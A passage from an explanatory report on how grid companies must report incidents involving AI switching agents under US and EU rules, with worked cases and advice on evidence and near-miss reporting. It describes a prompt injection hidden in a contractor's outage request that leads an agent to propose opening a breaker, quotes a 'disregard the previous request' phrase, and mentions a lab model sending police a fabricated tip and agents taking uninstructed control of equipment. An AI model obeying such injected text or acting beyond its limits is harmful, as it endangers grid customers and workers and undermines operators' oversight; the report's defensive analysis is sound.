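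If a company replaces an agent with a fixed algorithm, the new program may no longer meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which would end the high-risk duties. But little would change under the CIP standards, because the program could still open the same breaker.

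## Reporting an incident that involves an AI agent

If an AI agent's mistake cuts power to enough customers in the United States, the company must notify the Department of Energy within one hour, possibly before it knows why the breaker opened. Its reporting duties usually depend on the size of the disturbance and whether someone attacked a computer, and rarely on whether an AI agent was involved.

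### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

| Rule and version | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008-6 | Someone compromises or disrupts a covered system, or tries to | One hour for a compromise, end of the next calendar day for an attempt, seven days for updates | E-ISAC and CISA |
| EOP-004-4 | Listed grid events, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of demand for 15 minutes (200 MW at smaller companies) | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | NERC, and others named in the company's plan |
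| DOE-417 | Similar grid events, cyberattacks, or 50,000 customers without power for an hour | One hour, six hours or the next day, depending on the event; final report within 72 hours | Department of Energy |
| CIRCIA, final rule not yet published | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA |
| NIS2 directive (2022) | A significant incident, with or without an attacker | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or cyber response team |
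| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority |

NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). The deadlines under CIP-008 start when the company determines that a compromise or an attempt has occurred, which may be long after the event. Each company writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. Low-impact systems follow CIP-003 instead, as ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020) explains.

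FERC approved a replacement for CIP-008-6 in March 2026 as part of its virtualization rule. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1, 2028 as the start date for the new standards. But the formula it quotes, the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after May 26, 2026, gives July 1, 2028, so a company should confirm the date with NERC.

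EOP-004 and DOE-417 don't require an attacker. DOE-417, formerly called OE-417, also applies to distribution utilities, which NERC's standards mostly leave out.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does not yet require anyone to report incidents. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still open on November 11. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the rule will likely take effect in early 2027. Under the wording that article quotes, an incident counts only if it "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or its information. A mistake that an agent makes through its own authorized account probably doesn't meet that test.

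Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The vendor has two days to report such a disruption, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other incidents. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules for grid agents don't start until 2 December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect on these agents before then.

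Companies covered by the UK's 2018 regulations have 72 hours to report an incident that significantly affects supply. Australian companies have 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact on a critical asset, and 72 hours for a less serious one.

### Three cases on a clock

Suppose a US transmission operator with peak demand above 3,000 MW runs its switching agent on a server inside the protected network of a high-impact control center. Hour 0 is 10:00 on a Tuesday in each case. The last two rows show what a company in the EU would have to report after 2 December 2027 if the agent were high-risk.

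| Report | Wrong proposal approved, customers lose power | Outsider steers the agent, a check blocks the action | Operator catches a dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE-417 | Hour 1, then a final report by hour 72 | Hour 3 or hour 38 | None |
| EOP-004 | Hour 30 | None | None |
| CIP-008 | None, unless staff find an attack | Hour 3 or hour 38 | None |
| CIRCIA | None | None | None |
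| NIS2 | Hours 24 and 72, then a month later | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| AI Act | Day 2 or 15 if the harm is serious enough | Possible notice of risk | Possible notice of risk |

In the first case, the operator approves the agent's proposal to open breaker 204 at Elm, and 80,000 customers using 340 MW lose power. By 10:15 the loss has lasted 15 minutes and meets the Department of Energy's reporting threshold, so the department's form is due by 11:00. Staff can report the cause as unknown and correct it later. The EOP-004 report is due at 16:00 on Wednesday, the end of the next business day. NERC accepts the same form for this report, so the company can send one document to both. Sending it to NERC is easier than defending a decision not to report in an audit. The company could argue that EOP-004 covers uncontrolled losses that result from an emergency on the bulk grid, and that this loss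 came from a local mistake.

CIP-008 doesn't apply to an ordinary error by the agent. But if investigators find that someone tampered with the agent, the company must report the compromise within one hour of that finding.

If the same mistake had cut off 9,000 customers using 40 MW, the company would not have to file any of these federal reports, although its state commission might require one. A national regulator might therefore never learn of an equally serious error by the agent.

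The EU company would have to give an early warning under NIS2 if the outage counted as significant, which an outage this large probably would. If the incident were serious, the company would also have to tell the vendor immediately and then the authorities. It is less clear whether Article 73 applies, because a two-hour outage is serious but may not be "irreversible" unless it damaged equipment.

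In the second case, a contractor's outage request contains a hidden instruction for the agent to propose opening breaker 204 at once. The agent proposes this, and the N-1 check rejects it. At noon, security staff conclude that the instruction was deliberate. If this was only an attempt, the report is due by the end of Wednesday (hour 38). But an outsider controlled what the agent wrote, even though the breaker never moved. If that counts as compromising a covered system, the report is due by 13:00 (hour 3). NERC's definitions predate agents of this kind and don't settle the question, so the cautious choice is to report by 13:00.

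Whether the company must report the incident also depends on where the text came from and where the agent runs. If a planner had innocently written "disregard the previous request", there would have been no attack, and the company would probably not have to report it. If the agent ran on the business network with a one-way data feed, the attempt would probably fall outside CIP-008.

In the third case, the agent proposes closing a breaker onto a line where a crew is working. The proposal passes the software checks because the crew's tag is missing from the database. The operator remembers a phone call from the crew and rejects the proposal. Closing the breaker could have killed someone, but the company does not have to report the incident to any US federal agency.

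### Testing the claim that such errors need no report

In the United States, nobody has to report a bad AI recommendation that was never acted on. The third case supports the common claim that the same is true of any AI error with no attacker and no outage, but in several other situations such an error must be reported.

A grid disturbance can be reportable even if no customer loses power. EOP-004 covers the unexpected loss of three or more transmission facilities from a common cause, a voltage 10% too high or too low for 15 minutes, and the complete loss of monitoring at a staffed control center for 30 minutes. An agent could cause the last of these by flooding the SCADA system with requests until the system stops responding. A wrong line rating can also lead to an overload, and TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to tell its reliability coordinator what it did to bring the grid back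 within limits.

Separate reporting rules cover work-related deaths and injuries. Most US employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours. If the operator in the third case had approved the proposal and a worker had died, the company would have had to report the death even if no customer had been affected.

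From December 2027, grid companies in the EU will have to suspend a high-risk agent that poses a risk, and report it, even if nobody has been hurt. A single rejected proposal from the agent may not trigger this duty, but repeated ones of the same kind probably would. NIS2 already defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and lets companies report one voluntarily.

### Voluntary routes for a near miss

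NERC's event analysis program is the best place to report an incident in which an agent gave bad engineering advice. The company and its regional body work out what went wrong, and NERC publishes the lessons without naming the company, as it did for the one on invalid automatic generation control (AGC) targets. The program classifies events by their effect on the grid, so a company would have to voluntarily report a near miss that didn't affect it.

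The E-ISAC is better suited to reports of hidden text, because other companies may receive the same text. It keeps the information companies share from NERC's enforcement staff. Reports of agent errors unrelated to security are less useful to its analysts, although the analysts could still warn other users of the same product.

Public AI incident databases reach people outside the industry, including the developers of language models. But the best known, the AI Incident Database, draws mostly on news reports, which don't cover rejected switching proposals. A company would also have to remove so much detail about its network that engineers elsewhere might learn little from the entry.

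A newer reporting route is a poor fit for all three cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want organizations to voluntarily share such incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The agent in the first and third cases gave bad advice but stayed within its task. The second case is excluded as prompt injection. An agent that gained access to SCADA's command interface without instruction would fit, since the agencies list unauthorized control of physical equipment as an example.

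### Evidence to keep

Ordinary incident procedures may not collect the records that agents leave. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes AWS customers who had no logs of prompts, model versions or agents' decisions when they needed to investigate, and nobody can recreate such logs afterwards.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the vendor changed something before the error |
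| Full prompt, including the company's standing instructions | Which instructions the agent had |
| Inputs, with their original timestamps | Whether the data was old or wrong, or contained an outsider's instructions |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether a study failed or the agent misread it |
| Queue entry and every later edit | Whether the command matched the proposal |
| Approval time, the approver and what the screen showed | Whether the operator had the time and the evidence to judge |
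| Grid state: breaker positions, flows, limits and tags | Whether the proposal was wrong at that moment |

The grid state is the easiest record to lose, because the next EMS run may overwrite the current solution within a minute or so. An EMS can save that solution for engineers to reload later, and the software should save a copy automatically with each proposal. Staff should export the agent's records before they reinstall or update anything, and ask the vendor to keep the exact model version available.

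An agent's explanation of its actions after an incident is weak evidence. If an investigator asks the agent why it chose breaker 204, its language model will write a plausible answer that may have little to do with how it produced the proposal. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating the agent's account of its own actions as a claim. Logs made by the systems that received the agent's commands are better evidence because the agent didn't write them.

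Two incidents in the same article show why utilities should keep logs for a long time. One AI laboratory's model sent the police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days, and another laboratory notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there. A utility that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had none left to check in either case. The 2024 proposal for CIRCIA would make companies keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Two years is also a reasonable minimum for records of a near miss.

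### Why an incident may not happen twice

On May 14, 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to manage AI incidents. NIST announced the resulting report on November 2 (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The opening talk, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), divided incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction, including operational failures in critical infrastructure. Existing incident procedures mostly address attacks.

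Participants found that ordinary security monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behavior, according to ExecutiveGov. Cutting off one computer may not stop an agent that can work through several connected services. Incidents can also be hard to reproduce, because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions.

One reason an error may not recur on replay is that the agent's choice of words is partly random. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer to certain inputs 2% of the time. An engineer who replays the case 20 times has only a 33% chance of seeing the error, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33. A 95% chance would take about 150 replays. A vendor that closes the case after ten clean replays therefore has very little evidence that the agent won't repeat the error.

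Replaying an incident also requires the original conditions, which change constantly in a control room. Since the incident, the vendor may have replaced the model, the database may now show the correct breaker position, and someone may have edited a document the agent read. Investigators can usually establish what happened from complete records, even if the error never recurs, but if they have only the agent's final recommendation, they may not be able to tell a model error from bad data.

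MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A grid company's prompts may contain network diagrams and switching sequences. The company can keep the originals under strict access rules and send outsiders a version without equipment names.

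NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on attacks and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. The part on misuse and malfunction would help with the first and third cases, but NIST has set no deadline for either part.

### The case for near-miss reports and the case against

Current reports give little idea of how often control-room agents produce dangerous advice. Most wrong proposals never cause an outage, so the reporting rules don't cover them. A single utility also sees too few to recognize a pattern. If 40 utilities use a product with a fault that produces a dangerous recommendation at each of them once every two years, there will be about 20 a year in total, but each utility will probably treat its own as a fluke.

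Experience with cyber reports suggests that requiring companies to report incidents may not produce much data. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) cites a NERC count of 16 reports under CIP-008-6 in the standard's first four years, none of which involved an actual compromise that met the reporting definition. The low count could mean either that attacks on covered systems are rare or that companies set their criteria for an attempted compromise too high.

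Aviation offers a more encouraging model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and controllers, who get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. They are more willing to admit mistakes because NASA can't punish them. Grid companies might be less open with NERC because it also enforces reliability standards.

Utilities object that they already report the same event several times. In the first case, the outage leads to at least two reports, and if an attacker had been involved, the utility would also have to report to CISA and the E-ISAC. A publicly traded company might also have to tell its investors within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident was material. The people who can answer the questions in these reports may still be restoring power when the first deadlines pass.

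In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, heard from a panel of six industry representatives, two of them from energy. According to Ampyx Cyber, the energy participants named eight federal regulations they considered duplicative or conflicting. But GAO attributed most of the energy findings to one or two people, and nobody on the panel represented cooperatives or city-owned utilities. In a separate review, GAO counted 19 federal cybersecurity regulations for energy. Only two of them, CIP-008-6 and DOE-417, require incident reports. Much of the overlap comes from rules written for other sectors or for all sectors.

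One participant raised a different objection, that reporting rules can require companies to disclose details that the CIP standards require them to protect. A report on an agent's near miss would often contain such details, because its most useful parts are the prompt and the grid state.

The government has promised to reduce the overlap. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The National Law Review describes an exception for companies that report to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Until the rule is public, it is unclear whether a DOE-417 report would qualify.

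Neither objection rules out near-miss reports, because nobody in the United States currently has to file one about an AI agent. The burden would come from the number of reports. An agent that makes 720 proposals a day and gets 2% wrong would produce about 14 errors a day, and reporting each one would make the serious ones hard to find. A workable scheme would cover only proposals that passed every software check and could have caused an injury, an outage or an overload if a person had approved them. Companies could have weeks instead of hours to report, since a near miss requires no emergency response. Form DOE-417 could also have a box for incidents in which an AI system played a part, which would add almost no work for companies.

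A voluntary reporting scheme without penalties is the better first step because it would show how common these incidents are before regulators decide whether to require reports. But companies with the worst agents, or with operators too busy to notice errors, would probably report least.

### When the vendor finds the fault

A vendor sometimes learns of an error before its customers do. It might discover, for example, that an update two months ago made its switching agent confuse the two halves of a busbar. In the United States, none of the rules above requires the vendor to tell a grid company. The company's supplier plan under CIP-013 may not cover the error either, because bad switching advice may be neither a security incident nor a vulnerability. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to cover incident notices, access to evidence and the right to audit.

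The language model's developer may be a separate company that doesn't know which utilities use its model. In that case, the developer has to notify the agent's vendor of a fault, and the vendor has to notify each utility. The contract should set a time limit for each step, such as 24 hours for a fault that could change a recommendation. It should also require the vendor to identify the affected versions and dates, and to describe the error well enough for the utility to search its records.

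Whoever finds the error needs to tell the shift operator first, because the agent may still be making proposals. The control room can disconnect the agent while engineers search two months of queue entries for the same error. They should start with orders not yet carried out and values still in use, then look for past outages the error may have caused. If the utility acted on a wrong proposal and this affected neighboring utilities, it should tell its reliability coordinator.

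Finding an old error can also start a new deadline. If the search shows that an outsider planted the fault and compromised a covered system, the company has one hour from that determination to report it under CIP-008, even though the update is two months old. If the fault was an ordinary mistake, the company may only have to correct the cause it gave in an earlier outage report.

Other utilities may use the same product without knowing that it has a fault. The vendor knows who its customers are, but NERC's standards don't require it to warn them. A utility can report the fault to the E-ISAC, and NERC can then issue an alert to every registered company. Distribution utilities outside NERC's registry might not hear about the fault unless the vendor contacts them.

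EU law will make more of this the vendor's duty from December 2027. A provider that learns its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements will have to correct, disable or withdraw it and inform the companies using it. If the fault poses a risk to health or safety, the provider will also have to inform the authorities, even if no serious incident has occurred.
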